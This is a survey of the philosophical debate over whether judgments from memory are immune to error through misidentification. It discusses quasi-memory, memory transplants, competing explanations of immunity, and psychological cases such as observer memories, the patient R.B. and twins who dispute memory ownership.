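The two accounts differ over what Jane should believe if a trustworthy friend tells her only "You never saw that church". If Shoemaker is right, she should still be able to conclude that somebody saw it. Evans calls that kind of conclusion a shot in the dark, and if he is right, her judgment would be immune on the survival test. Ordinary behaviour supports Evans. A man who learns that he was never on the seaside holiday he seems to remember will suppose that he dreamed it or has been looking at his sister's photographs, not that he has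 someone else's accurate memory of it.

If Jane's friend also tells her about the operation, Jane can conclude that Paul saw the church. Evans can accept this, because she would be relying on what she has learned about the surgery. The surgeon, who has no memory of Venice, could reach the same conclusion by listening to Jane describe the scene.

Roache (2006) defends quasi-memory and describes the reasoning differently. A person who quasi-remembers doing something can infer only that somebody did it, and whether she was that person is a further question. The inference is valid because nothing counts as a quasi-memory unless somebody had the experience. But Jane can't use it until she has some reason to think she has a quasi-memory rather than a dream.

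Shoemaker's answer to this difficulty is that people usually take for granted, without checking, that an apparent memory comes from a real experience, and he thinks quasi-rememberers would do the same. The question is then whether Jane may take for granted only that her apparent memory comes from *somebody's* experience, or whether she takes for granted that it comes from her own.

Parfit thought that our apparent memories come with the belief that the experiences were ours, but that this belief is separable from the memories. People who often quasi-remembered the lives of others would no longer form it automatically. If memory transplants became as common as blood transfusions, a patient who woke up with a vivid impression of Venice might well reason just as Shoemaker describes, thinking "Someone saw this. Was it me?" and checking his passport for stamps.

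A test of logical immunity requires that the patient have the same ground as we do, and a defender of Evans can question whether he does. If apparent memories in the patient's world no longer represent him as the one who saw things, his ground is different from ours, and its vulnerability doesn't show that ours is vulnerable. If they still represent him that way, he has learned to discount that part of them, as people discount the bent look of a stick in water, and to use the rest as evidence.

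Evans needs the first-personal part to belong to memory itself, while Parfit needs it to belong to a belief that normally accompanies memory. In ordinary life, memory and the first-personal part occur together so reliably that we can hardly decide between these views by introspection. Real cases might help. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, by Klein and Nichols, describes a patient whose accurate memories lacked the sense of being his.

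Evans also needs more than this claim about what memories represent. Pryor and Coliva accept that apparent memories are first-personal but deny that judgments based on them have logical immunity. Their position is consistent because something that represents the wrong person can still be good evidence for a weaker claim. If a neighbour says that the Smith boy broke a window when it was really the Jones boy, her statement may still be good evidence that some boy broke it. Evans has to show that Jane's apparent memory cannot support "Someone saw that church" in the same way. His best evidence is that nobody would retreat to this weaker claim, but that may be only because people know that memory transplants do not happen.

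### Morgan's defence of logical immunity

Morgan thinks Evans was right, and in *Memory without identity* he answers two more recent arguments for Shoemaker's conclusion. In the first, Coliva and Wright argue that a rememberer who came to doubt "I am the person from whose past this impression comes" would have to give up "I saw that church", so her judgment presupposes that identity. Morgan objects that, by this test, every judgment would presuppose such an identity. He also replies by considering what a person learns when someone questions the identity.

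Morgan illustrates this with the Warren Commission, which concluded that President Kennedy was killed by a lone gunman with no connections to any intelligence service. Suppose a reader believes the Commission until a critic whom he trusts more tells him, "The person who shot Kennedy was really an agent of the CIA". The reader gives up the belief that the gunman had no such connections. He still has grounds to believe that there was exactly one gunman, but they now include the critic's testimony as well as the Commission's, because the critic presupposed this, without asserting it, by saying "the person who shot Kennedy".

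Telling Jane "You are not the person from whose past your impression comes" has the same fault as the challenge about the crossed legs, because it implies that there is such a person. If she then concludes that somebody else saw the church, part of her knowledge comes from the speaker. "Your memory is not working properly" also makes her withdraw her judgment, but it does not imply that her impression comes from someone else's past. Morgan accepts that this second challenge reveals a real presupposition.

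Coliva could try to raise the doubt without implying that there is such a person. Morgan replies that the word "the" carries this implication whether or not a speaker wants it. That reply is not enough by itself, because a speaker can avoid the word and say "Perhaps this comes from your past, perhaps from someone else's, and perhaps from nobody's", and Jane would still have to withdraw her claim. Morgan's other reply works better against this version. If the impression may come from nobody's past, Jane no longer has grounds to think that *anyone* saw the church, and a mistake that leaves her knowing nothing about who saw it does not look like misidentification. Coliva could restore that knowledge only by stating in the doubt itself that someone saw the church.

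The second argument, from Pryor, is that memory can give Jane knowledge that someone saw the church even though she did not see it herself. Morgan accepts that this is plausible in an imagined case. A woman's apparent memories are never dreams or fantasies, so they could easily go wrong only by coming from somebody else. When she seems to remember being on a ship, she is reliably right that someone was on a ship, but not that she was. She may even know this about herself. It might then be reasonable to say that "I was on a ship" misidentifies its subject.

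But Morgan builds a matching case from the woman who mistakes an itch for a pain. In this case, she could easily make that mistake only if someone else's pain caused the itch. So when she judges "I am in pain", she is reliably right that someone is in pain. If the memory judgment involves misidentifying its subject, so does this one, and hardly anybody wants to say that about pain. Morgan concludes that no version of which-misidentification makes memory vulnerable without making introspection vulnerable too.

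This argument works only if the two cases match, and a defender of Shoemaker can point to a difference. The woman with the itch is wrong about her own sensation, whatever caused it. Jane does not seem to make a comparable mistake, because the church was white and the cloud was dark, and if Paul had looked at a different church, she would now seem to remember that one. Shoemaker's definition requires the mistaken identity to be the *only* thing wrong, and Jane's case fits that requirement better than the woman's does.

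Morgan could answer that Jane does make another mistake, because she wrongly takes something to be her own memory. But for Shoemaker, this mistake is the misidentification itself, not an additional one. The argument from pain cannot persuade someone who already thinks that Jane's apparent memory gives her knowledge of Paul's past.

Morgan also has a reason for wanting the result. Philosophers who deny that memory has logical immunity usually deny it for the ways we know our own bodies too, and allow it only for judgments about our own minds. This could suggest that the self is purely mental. Coliva thinks the inference fails, since a living human being can be aware of itself as the thinker of a thought. Morgan agrees that it isn't a valid deduction, but thinks the difference in immunity between judgments about mind and body would still need explaining. There is no such difference to explain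 if memory judgments and judgments about one's body are also immune.

### Who "I" refers to after a transplant

Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, also agrees with Evans that transplants do not undermine immunity, but thinks he gave only one of several possible reasons. In her example, neuroscientists remove the parts of Earl's brain that store his experience of looking up at the coloured windows of the Sagrada Familia, a church in Barcelona, and graft them onto Larry's brain. Larry, who has never visited Barcelona, wakes up with the impression of having been in the church and judges "I was in the Sagrada Familia".

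Salje accepts that Larry's apparent memory presents the visitor as "me", but she thinks this leaves open whom "me" refers to. Most philosophers hold that "I" in a thought refers to whoever is thinking it, and in ordinary life there is only one candidate. But John Campbell had distinguished different ways a thought can be someone's own, to make sense of people with schizophrenia who report that somebody has put thoughts into their minds. Salje develops his idea and finds three relations that a person normally has to her own thoughts: she can find the thought in her mind by introspection, her brain keeps the thought going, and her own beliefs and experiences gave it its content.

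In Larry's case, these relations may hold for different people:

| Who counts as the thinker | Whom "I" refers to | Is the judgment true? | Why it is not misidentification, according to Salje |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who can introspect the thought | Larry | No | The memory supported only a claim about Larry himself, so he is wrong about what he did |
| The one whose experience gave the thought its content | Earl | Yes | There is no error |
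| The one whose brain sustains the thought | Larry, Earl or nobody in particular | No, yes, or neither clearly true nor false | If "I" does not refer to one person, it cannot refer to the wrong one |

The third row has several answers because it is unclear whose brain tissue this is. It may have become Larry's once it was working in his head, or it may still be Earl's, especially if he has only lent it. There may also be no single answer, just as there may be none about whose heart a transplanted heart is. Parfit's example avoids this puzzle because the surgeons copy Paul's traces into Jane's own brain.

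Salje also considers the objection that remembering is partly reconstruction. Psychologists have found that people's moods, later knowledge and present situation affect what they recall, so Larry probably contributes some of the details himself. She replies that the claim that matters, that the person in question was in the Sagrada Familia, comes entirely from Earl's experience.

She concludes that memory judgments are immune on every reading, but for different reasons, so philosophers should not expect immunity to have the same explanation everywhere. She doubts there is a fact about which reading is correct, because our concept of ourselves developed in conditions where nobody had to choose between them.

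If "I" refers to Earl in Larry's memory judgment, then Larry could, oddly, truly think "I was in the Sagrada Familia" and then, after looking through his old passports, truly think "I have never been to Barcelona". Salje notes that on this reading "I" can change its reference partway through a person's reasoning. The reading also assumes that the "I" in Larry's judgment refers to the same person as the "me" in his apparent memory. If "me" referred to Earl but "I" referred to Larry, Larry would be applying information about Earl to himself, which is very close to the error that Shoemaker described.

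The most natural reading is that "I" refers to Larry, and here Salje relies on Evans's disputed claim that the apparent memory supports only a judgment about Larry himself. But on the reading where "I" refers to nobody in particular, she says that Larry's impressions do seem to support the claim that *someone* was in the Sagrada Familia. Larry has the same impressions in both cases, so it is hard to see why the reference of "I" should change what they support. If they also support that claim when "I" refers to Larry, then he is right that someone was there and wrong only in thinking it was him.

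## Explanations of why memory judgments would be immune

Philosophers who agree that memory judgments are immune to error through misidentification can disagree about why. Their explanations affect whether judgments based on other sources of information about the past, such as diaries and letters, could share this immunity. Such judgments cannot share it if it comes from something that only memory has, but they might if it comes from something more general.

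### Immunity that memory keeps

Shoemaker's view that memory preserves immunity without creating it suggests the simplest explanation. A man who feels his arm go up and judges "I am waving" doesn't have to work out whose arm it is. If memory only retains what he learned, a year later he still doesn't have to work out whose arm it was. This fits Evans's picture, which Recanati quotes, of people as "gatherers, transmitters and storers of information" who can keep any information they have until later.

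Memory judgments can also keep a mistake, as in Shoemaker's case of the blush in the mirror, and the mistake may become harder to see. Suppose a woman in a yellow raincoat is talking to friends in a café with a mirrored wall. She often moves her hands without noticing when she talks. An acquaintance passing the window waves back at their table, and the friends ask who waved first. The woman has just seen a figure in a yellow raincoat raising one hand in the mirror, so she judges "I was the one who waved". The figure was in fact a stranger at the next table, wearing the same kind of coat.

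A year later the friends talk about that afternoon, and she says from memory, "I was the one who waved". She is still wrong because she mistook the person who waved for herself. If a friend produces a photograph that shows the stranger waving, she will retreat to the claim that someone in a yellow raincoat waved, as she would have done in the café. But she is no longer looking at a mirror or comparing coats, so if we considered only her present thoughts, we would find no identity premise and might count her judgment as immune. To find out whether a memory judgment is immune, we therefore have to look at how the person first got the information.

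That may be difficult if she has forgotten the mirror and retains only the belief that she waved. She could no longer cite the identity premise as a reason. In *The Epistemological Disunity of Memory*, Teroni defends the Past Reason Theory for memory of facts, which holds that such a belief still rests on the reasons the person had when she formed it. On this theory, her judgment remains vulnerable, although she can't tell that it is. This seems right, since forgetting how one made a mistake does not correct it. Teroni warns against extending the theory beyond memory of facts, and someone who can still picture the scene does seem to have a present reason also.

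The preservation of earlier judgments cannot be the whole explanation, because people also make judgments from memory that they never made at the time. Someone recalling a dinner may realise only now that she was sitting with her back to the door. Shoemaker's version allows for this, since it requires only that she *could* have made an immune judgment then. But then memory must preserve her experience, or the information in it, and not just her earlier judgments.

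A more serious difficulty is that preserving information is not enough to preserve immunity. When surgeons copy Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, they preserve what Paul learned by looking at the church in Venice. Paul's judgment "I see a church" was immune, but Jane's judgment "I saw that church" is not. Hers could inherit his immunity only if the information had stayed with the person who first had it, and Shoemaker and Evans disagree about whether memory guarantees this. A diary preserves information too. Its writer may have felt herself walking to the harbour, but a reader who mistakes the diary for her own can still be wrong about who walked there.

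### What the concepts leave unexplained

Another approach appeals to a concept's possession conditions, which are what a person must be able to do to have the concept. Arguably, a person has the concept of pain only if she is willing to judge "I am in pain" simply because she feels pain. If she first wanted to find out whose pain it was, we would doubt that she understood the word. This condition on having the concept would explain why the judgment involves no identification.

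Bermúdez (2012), in *Memory judgements and immunity to error through misidentification*, accepts that the requirements for having a concept can explain why many first-person judgments are immune, but argues that this explanation does not extend to judgments from autobiographical memory. One possible reason is that a man who has lost all memory of his own life can still understand "I have been to Venice" and believe it because his wife tells him so. He has every concept that the judgment involves but can't make it from memory, so having those concepts can't require a person to make such judgments directly from memory, in the way that having the concept of pain might require her to judge directly from what she feels.

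Bermúdez nevertheless holds that memory judgments are immune. Instead of appealing to the concepts, he offers a separate account for memory, which also covers how people rely on the immunity when they reason. Suppose a woman remembers eating oysters last night and now feels sick. She may conclude that someone who ate oysters last night is sick. If her memory supported only the claim that *somebody* ate oysters, she would need the further premise that she was that person, as she would if she had only read "Ate oysters" in a diary. People regularly draw such conclusions from memory without that premise, and a good explanation of the immunity should show why they are entitled to.

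Concepts still matter, because a judgment can lose its immunity if the thinker uses a different concept of the same thing. If Recanati feels that his legs are crossed and judges "François Recanati's legs are crossed", he is right, but he relies on his belief that he is François Recanati, and a person can be wrong about who he is. Recanati makes the same point about time. Someone who sees rain and judges "It is raining now" can't have the wrong time in mind, but if she judges "It is raining at 3 pm", she could be wrong about the time because her watch may be slow. So a memory judgment is immune only if the rememberer thinks of herself as "I", even if the concept "I" does not explain why memory supports the judgment.

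### The rememberer as part of what she remembers

Fernández (2014) tries to explain this immunity by what memories represent. He claims that a memory represents a past perception of an event, and that a perception represents some of the relations between the perceiver and the event. Someone who sees a church, for example, sees it in front of her and some way off. If she later remembers the church, she also remembers standing in that relation to it. A person is therefore always one of the things her own memories are about.

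In *Memory: A Self-Referential Account* (2019), Fernández adds that a memory also represents its own origin. James (2021), in *Immunity to error through misidentification and the functionalist, self-reflexive account*, sets out the view as follows. If a person S has a memory M, which she would express by saying that she remembers that q, then M represents that it was caused by S's having perceived that q in some perceptual experience P.

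The book defines immunity as follows. A person S judges, on a ground G, that she has a certain property. Her judgment is immune relative to G if there could not be a person S\* such that:

1. G represents S\* as having the property;
2. G is fully accurate;
3. S mistakenly thinks that she is S\*;
4. S's judgment is false because of this mistake.

If Fernández is right about memory, Jane's apparent memory represents that she saw the church and that her seeing it caused the memory. She never saw the church, so her apparent memory is not fully accurate, and the second condition fails. The same is true whenever someone seems to remember doing what another person did. On his account, memory judgments are immune because misidentification is impossible when the memory is fully accurate.

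Fernández therefore agrees with Evans that Jane has an illusion about her own past. But Evans has to deny that Jane's apparent memory gives her any knowledge about who saw the church, while Fernández can allow that she learns a good deal from it, because he needs it to be inaccurate in only one respect. His argument does depend on his view of what memories represent, which Michaelian rejects in *Episodic memory is not immune to error through misidentification*.

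### James's objection

James grants that the immunity follows from these definitions but thinks they make it uninteresting. In his example, from the cartoon *Bob's Burgers*, Aunt Gayle tells her family that the actress Delta Burke once winked and made "finger guns" at her in New York. Her sister Linda, who was there too, says that it happened to Linda. James supposes that Gayle is sincere, saw the wink, and remembers everything correctly except whom Burke was winking at.

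Fernández counts a mental image as a memory of an event if it is the kind of image that tends to come from experiencing the event and to make the person believe both that the event happened and that she experienced it. According to James, Gayle's image meets this condition, and her judgment "Delta Burke winked at me" looks like a clear case of misidentification. But Fernández's definition of misidentification excludes it because Gayle's memory is not fully accurate.

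James contrasts Gayle with someone in pain. A person who feels a pain can rule out that she has mistaken someone else's pain for her own, even if the sensation is not really a pain. Gayle can't rule out that she has mistaken Linda for herself, and she could sensibly wonder whether she has. Learning that a *fully accurate* memory could never mislead her in this way would not help, because she would first have to know that her own memory was accurate about whom Burke winked at. James concludes that Fernández has secured the immunity "by fiat", and compares this with the trivial sense in which people remember only their own experiences.

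Fernández (2021), in *Defending functionalism and self-reference in memory*, replies that the example is ambiguous. If Gayle pictures the wink as though Burke were looking at her, her memory is inaccurate, because he was not. If she pictures the scene from outside, with herself in it, Fernández denies that she is remembering the wink.

He also argues that the thesis would be uninteresting without the requirement of full accuracy. Suppose he misremembers standing in front of a tree last week, and somebody else happened to stand in front of it then. His judgment is false of him but true of the other person. If that counted as misidentification, memory judgments would fail to be immune simply because memory is fallible, and nobody disputes that it is.

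The tree case shows that the definition needs a condition that excludes coincidences. But requiring knowledge, as Shoemaker and Pryor do, would be enough, because Fernández's false memory gives him no knowledge that anyone stood in front of the tree. Neither Shoemaker's requirement nor Pryor's excludes Gayle's case, since she seems to know from her memory that Burke winked at someone. Whether they exclude Jane's case is the old dispute between Shoemaker and Evans. Requiring full accuracy excludes all three cases, so James has reason to complain.

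The requirement also counts too many judgments as immune. Suppose a woman finds a note on the kitchen table that reads "The person reading this locked the back door". If the note is fully accurate, then she locked the door, so by Fernández's definition her judgment "I locked the back door" is immune relative to the note. But perhaps her lodger left the note to remind himself. When she discovers this, she will conclude that somebody locked the door and that it was the lodger, which is how people respond when they have misidentified someone. Fernández could reply that a memory represents its owner by its nature, whereas a note represents its reader only because of its wording. This difference is real, but his definition doesn't include it.

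Fernández thinks the immunity reveals that people conceive of themselves as having a history, not only as thinking things or as physical things that take up space. James also objects that this conclusion follows directly from Fernández's view of what memories represent, and would be just as well supported if nobody had ever mentioned immunity. Fernández answers that the same conclusion can be supported in two ways. If the immunity suggests that memories represent their owners, and this in turn suggests that people conceive of themselves as having a past, then the immunity also suggests that people conceive of themselves that way.

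Fernández is right about this if there is independent evidence for the immunity, such as how odd it would be for someone who remembers a beach to ask "Somebody was there, but was it me?" His view of memory could then gain support from explaining the immunity. But he can't also use that view to prove the immunity to a follower of Shoemaker, who would first want a reason to accept the view.

### The Simple View and the type of experience

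Some philosophers think the identity-premise test fully explains immunity. On the Simple View, a judgment is immune if and only if its grounds include no identity premise. Morgan defends this view and doubts that a deeper explanation is needed.

Critics have asked whether the Simple View can explain the difference between logical and de facto immunity, since a judgment's grounds either include an identity or they don't. Morgan answers that there is no such difference in the case of memory. He also mentions Giovanni Merlo's objection that the view cannot easily account for which-misidentification. The man who smelled skunk in his garden is a difficult case for the view, at least if McGlynn is right that the man relied on no identity.

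García-Carpintero (2018), in *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification*, argues that the Simple View "will not do" and that an explanation of immunity must draw on an account of first-person thought. But García-Carpintero agrees with Shoemaker about memory, so someone can want a deeper explanation of immunity in general without thinking that memory has logical immunity.

Recanati thinks that the Simple View is true but incomplete, because it does not explain *why* some judgments need not rely on an identity. It is not enough that people make these judgments directly from experience, without inference, because someone who sees a dog on the mat and takes it for the cat also judges directly from experience, and her judgment is vulnerable to misidentification. Defining "not inferred" to mean that the thinker has no weaker claim to retreat to would pick out the right judgments,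 but it would only redescribe their immunity.

His own explanation appeals to the type of experience behind the judgment, which he calls its mode. Feeling the position of one's limbs, seeing and remembering are different types of experience with different functions. The first has the function of informing a person about her own body. So if she feels crossed legs, the type of experience determines that they are hers, whereas sight can inform her about anyone's legs.

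According to Recanati, the function of memory is to retain information about episodes that the rememberer experienced. Suppose someone seems to remember visiting Rome with Julia. He may have planned the visit and never gone, or he may have gone to Athens instead, or gone with Mary. But he can't sensibly wonder whether somebody else visited Rome with Julia, because if the memory is of anyone's past, it is of his own.

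Recanati also describes this as a condition on when an experience is accurate. If it looks to someone as if it is raining, her experience is accurate only if it is raining where she is and the rain affects her eyes. Rain in Tibet doesn't make it accurate. In the same way, an episode in another person's life doesn't make someone's memory accurate, however closely it matches the memory.

Recanati's explanation so far may sound like Fernández's, but it does not require the rememberer to be part of what the memory represents. He borrows Evans's comparison with a photograph, whose content might be only that some red ball is on top of some yellow square. To check the photograph's accuracy, we have to look at the particular ball and square that were photographed, but they need not be part of its content. Similarly, a memory might represent only a church under a dark cloud, while the fact that it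 is a memory determines whose past we should check it against. Recanati thinks his explanation works whether or not the rememberer is part of the content, so Michaelian's criticism of Fernández does not apply to it.

He does not try to show that the immunity would survive a memory transplant. He says that quasi-memory takes us "outside the normal functioning of memory", and Shoemaker could agree. It also isn't clear that a state's function can settle what happens when the state goes wrong. Suppose a woman has a thermometer with a sensor in her garden and a display in her kitchen. When the display shows thirty degrees, she judges that it is thirty degrees in the garden, without asking what place the number is about. Then a child moves the sensor to the greenhouse next door. We could say either that the thermometer is now wrong about the garden, or that it is right about the greenhouse and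 the woman is wrong about the place. The sensor's function explains why she never asks about the place, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer one description over the other.

Jane's apparent memory leaves us with the same choice. Recanati's treatment of crossed nerves suggests he would say she has an illusion about her own past. He thinks a person whose nerves run to someone else's legs has an illusion about her own legs, because the function of the feeling is to inform her about her own body. But the sensor in the greenhouse also had the function of reporting on the garden. The type of experience explains why people do not wonder whose past they are remembering, but to show that Jane has no knowledge of Paul's past, Recanati would still need something like Evans's argument.

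Several of these explanations could be correct at once, and Salje expects different cases of immunity to need different explanations. But they set different conditions for a state to meet. Suppose a woman reads "Walked to the harbour" in a diary and judges "I walked to the harbour". The explanations give different reasons why her judgment would not be immune.

| Where the immunity comes from | What a state needs before its judgments are immune | The diary entry |
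|---|---|---|
| Preservation | It keeps information that first supported an immune judgment, and keeps it for the same person | Not immune: the reader may not be the person who had the information |
| The concepts in the judgment (Bermúdez denies that this works for memory) | Nobody could have the concepts without being ready to judge directly from such states | Not immune: people who have never kept a diary can understand the judgment |
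| What the state represents | It represents its owner as the one who perceived the event | Not immune, although a note about "the person reading this" would pass |
| Absence of an identity premise | It supports "I was F" without the help of "that one is me" | Not immune if she relies on "The writer of this diary is me"; harder to say if she simply believes what she reads |
| The type of experience | Its type settles whose past it concerns | Not immune: people can read about anybody's past |

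## Observer, disowned and borrowed memories as counterexamples

Philosophers invented Jane's memory of Venice, so critics can object that it leaves out something important about memory. Psychologists have described real memories that also seem to threaten immunity. Some people remember an event as if they had watched themselves from across the room. One patient recalled scenes from his own life that felt like somebody else's. Some people seem to remember doing things that their sisters or friends did. Such a memory is a counterexample only if it leads someone to judge "I was F" falsely because she has mistaken another person for herself.

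### Memories seen from outside

A woman who remembers giving a speech may picture the audience as she saw it from the lectern, or she may picture herself at the lectern, seen from the back of the hall. Georgia Nigro and Ulric Neisser, who studied these two kinds of memory with questionnaires in 1983, called the first a field memory and the second an observer memory. People reported both kinds, and their older memories were more often observer memories. People who concentrated on their feelings while remembering tended to report field memories. So the viewpoint in a memory can differ from the one the person had during the event.

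Philosophers disagree about whether this makes observer memories inaccurate. According to the editors' introduction to an issue of Estudios de Filosofía (2021), many think they are somehow distorted, while others think a memory can authentically represent a past experience from a detached point of view.

The threat to immunity comes from the figure in the scene that the rememberer takes to be herself. Suppose Nora and another girl wore identical rabbit costumes in a school play, and one of them tripped over a cable. Years later, Nora pictures two rabbits on the stage, seen from the audience, and judges "I tripped". She seems to have to work out which rabbit she was, as she would with a photograph. If the other girl tripped, Nora may be right about everything that happened on the stage and wrong only about which rabbit she was.

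Fernández argues that observer memories are not counterexamples to immunity, because a memory, in his view, represents where the rememberer was in relation to the event, among other things. If Nora's memory puts her next to the cable when she was on the other side of the stage, it is not fully accurate, so her mistake does not count as misidentification on his definition. If her memory puts her in the right place, it gives her no reason to think that she tripped.

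Michaelian rejects both this view of what memories represent and the definition of observer memory that Fernández uses. If a memory doesn't have to include the rememberer's position, Nora's memory can be fully accurate about the play even if she takes the wrong rabbit to be herself. He concludes that observer memory disproves the immunity claim. His objection fits his wider view that remembering is a form of imagining, which gives little reason to expect a memory to preserve the position from which a person once saw something.

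*Immunity to error through misidentification in observer memories* defends a "moderate separatist" account. It rejects an assumption behind the debate, that a rememberer who appears in her memory must be part of what the memory represents. On this account, she is part of what the memory represents in some kinds of observer memory but not in others, and the consequences for immunity differ.

A man sketches where everybody stood at a party and draws one figure for himself. He may put it in the wrong corner, but he can't have failed to recognise it, since it stands for him only because he meant it to. In a photograph of the party, however, he has to recognise himself, and he may pick out his cousin by mistake.

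Nora's memory could resemble either picture. If she puts herself into the scene as the rabbit who trips, as the man draws himself into the sketch, she relies on no identity premise, and her mistake is about what she did. If she instead pictures two rabbits and infers from the left one's bent ear that it was her, she relies on the premise "that rabbit is me", and her judgment is open to misidentification on any of the usual tests.

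The second version would refute the claim that *every* judgment from episodic memory is immune. It would not refute Shoemaker's claim that memory only preserves the immunity of an earlier judgment. Nora learned about the fall by seeing another girl trip, so she never made an immune judgment "I am tripping" that her memory could preserve. Also, probably few people use their observer memories like photographs. The woman who pictures herself at the lectern does not look for clues about who is giving the speech.

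### A patient whose memories felt like someone else's

In 2002, a car hit a 43-year-old engineer, known in the literature as R.B., while he was riding his bicycle. He had a head injury, among others, and lost most of his memory of the days around the accident. He could still recall his earlier life, but said he no longer "owned" those memories. He could picture himself studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but it felt as if his parents had described the scene from their own college days. Recalling a childhood visit to the beach was like looking at a photograph of another family's holiday.

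Klein and Nichols, who published the case, say that other people confirmed the events he described, and that he was no longer taking painkillers when they tested his memory. His memories of events after the accident felt like his own. Over about eight months, his older memories came to feel that way too, one at a time and in no order he could make out. During that time, he was not sad about having to learn to walk again. He knew he had once been able to walk, but it did not seem to him that *he* had been the one walking.

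The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that nobody can remember something without being convinced that he existed when it happened. Klein and Nichols think R.B.'s case shows that Reid was wrong. In their view, one part of the mind supplies the remembered scene and another supplies the sense that it happened to oneself. They think R.B.'s injury affected only the second.

R.B. did not misidentify anyone. Immunity rules out claiming somebody else's experience as one's own, but R.B. failed to feel that some of his own experiences were his. He also made no false judgment, since he never doubted "intellectually" that the scenes came from his own life.

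R.B.'s case bears on the dispute between Evans and Parfit. Evans's account requires the first-personal part of a memory to belong to the memory itself, but R.B. seems to have had all the rest without it. He also seems to have inferred that the scenes were his. *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (Klein, 2016) quotes him as saying "I can infer that they're about me because I know what they're about." Someone who concludes "I was on that beach" in this way relies on an identity premise. If a scene from a friend's life had entered R.B.'s memory and fitted his past equally well, he might have mistaken it for his own.

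A follower of Evans can fairly answer that R.B.'s ground lacked something that an ordinary rememberer's includes. But that answer implies that recalling a scene from one's own life is not enough for an immune judgment, and that the immunity depends on whatever R.B. had lost.

All of this assumes that Klein and Nichols described R.B. correctly, which Roache doubts in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*. R.B. compared his experience to imagining, so it may not have felt like remembering at all. His remark that "the scene was not my memory" could mean that the memory seemed to belong to someone else, if the stress is on "my", or that the scene did not seem to be a memory, if the stress is on "memory". If Roache is right, R.B.'s experiences were not ordinary memories that lacked only a sense of ownership. She could find no relevant remarks by R.B. beyond those Klein and Nichols had printed.

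Klein replied with further quotations from more than twenty pages of transcripts. In one, R.B. compares his memories to a film about himself that he did not make. Klein also points out that R.B. could contrast these older memories with the newer ones that he did own, and cites similar cases. People with depersonalization, who feel detached from their own minds or bodies, sometimes report that their memories feel like alien intrusions. In 1964 George Talland described a patient who recalled things accurately but couldn't experience the memories as his own.

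Klein also argues, less convincingly, that if Roache were right, an unprecedented number of imaginings would have had to turn into memories within a few months. But Roache thinks that R.B.'s states were memories all along and only felt like imaginings, and that feeling could wear off one memory at a time.

The reports also leave gaps unrelated to Roache. In *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations*, Klein (2013) accepts that they do not rule out a more ordinary explanation, that R.B. knew facts about his past and drew inferences from them. The same paper concludes that R.B. had no sense of reliving his experiences, although he had said of the evening in the lounge, "I am able to re-live it." It also states that third parties confirmed all of his memories, while in 2016 Klein claimed this only for those that somebody could check. R.B.'s own descriptions are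 the only measure of what he had lost. They make it plausible that people can recall a scene without the sense that it was theirs, but establishing this would take more than one patient.

### Twins who claim the same past

Immunity is supposed to rule out the opposite mistake, remembering someone else's experience as one's own, and twins often accuse each other of making it. The psychologists Sheen, Kemp and Rubin first described these disputes in *Twins dispute memory ownership* (2001). In one example, two sisters each remembered being sent home from school because her skirt was too short, though the school had sent only one of them home.

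In the first experiment, the psychologists interviewed 20 pairs of same-sex twins, each pair together, and asked for a memory in response to each of 45 words such as "bicycle" and "holiday". The pairs produced 36 memories that both twins claimed as their own or otherwise disagreed about. They discovered 21 of these disagreements during the interview, often with surprise.

In *Disputes over memory ownership* (2006), the same psychologists print a conversation between 54-year-old identical twins. One recalled hurting her elbow and knee when a wheel came off her roller skate, and the other replied that this had happened to *her*. They agreed that they had been on an old tennis court with someone called Marie and that one of them had skated home to fetch their mother, but each remembered being the one who was hurt. The first twin supported her claim by describing the bumpy ground with grass in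 it, though her sister's memory was just as detailed.

The psychologists then asked another 40 pairs of twins, by the later paper's count, whether they knew of any such dispute. Twenty-six pairs did, and supplied 33 disputed memories. The twins rated these as more vivid, more emotional and more real than memories that nobody disputed. At least one twin in such a dispute is usually wrong, so a person can't tell whose memory it is from how clearly she remembers it.

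Siblings and friends have such disputes too, but less often. It is unclear how much being a twin matters. Sheen and colleagues found no difference between identical and fraternal twins, whereas İkier and Tekcan (2003), in *Whose life is it anyway?*, found more disputed memories among identical ones. Krackow, DeLarge and colleagues (2023), in *Reality Monitoring and Metamemory in Twins and Friends*, had 60 twins and 49 friends carry out some actions and imagine others, then tested their memory. The twins recalled as many of the performed actions as the friends, but were more prone to confusion. This suggests that having more opportunities to compare memories is not the only reason twins have more disputes.

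In their 2006 paper, Sheen and colleagues sorted 77 disputed memories by what had happened and who the person reporting the memory thought it had happened to. On average, the people were just under ten years old at the time of the events.

| What happened | "It was me" | "It was the other one" | Uncertain or both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfortune, such as treading on a nail | 27 | 4 | 3 | 34 |
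| Wrongdoing or clumsiness, such as spilling a drink | 3 | 15 | 3 | 21 |
| Achievement, such as a spelling prize | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Memorable gift | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Act of daring | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| All memories (six were both misfortune and wrongdoing) | 52 | 14 | 11 | 77 |

People claimed all ten achievements for themselves but took the blame for only three of the 21 wrongdoings. Sheen and colleagues call this pattern self-serving, but people were also keen to claim the injuries, which is odd. None of the events was very serious, perhaps because people could have settled a dispute about a bad accident by checking for a scar or asking a parent. Tekcan, Küntay and Gülgöz (2004) likewise note in *Disputed memories of twins* that the disputed events were rather ordinary.

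Only the judgments in the column "It was me" could be counterexamples to the immunity of "I". In one dispute, each of two twins believes that the other put Monopoly money in the collection plate at church. Presumably one of them did it and now thinks his brother did. He has mistaken himself for his brother, but his judgment is "My brother did it", and the immunity claim doesn't cover memory judgments about other people.

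Even when both twins say "It was me", both may be right, because they may be remembering different events. Two girls who both skate may both have fallen, in different summers. This is hard to believe of the twins on the tennis court, since they agree about so much else. But the psychologists could not find out which of them was right, and parents were little help. The psychologists asked six parents for ten events each that had happened to only one twin. The twins disagreed with each other about two of the 60 events. In ten more cases, they agreed with each other but contradicted their parent, so either the parent or both twins were wrong.

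### Whether the mistaken twin misidentifies anyone

Suppose the second twin fell on the tennis court and the first skated home for help. Years later the first twin judges "I fell". She was there and saw the accident, so she has good grounds for thinking that one of the twins fell, but she is wrong about which one. This is very close to Pryor's which-misidentification and, unlike Jane's story, involves no surgery.

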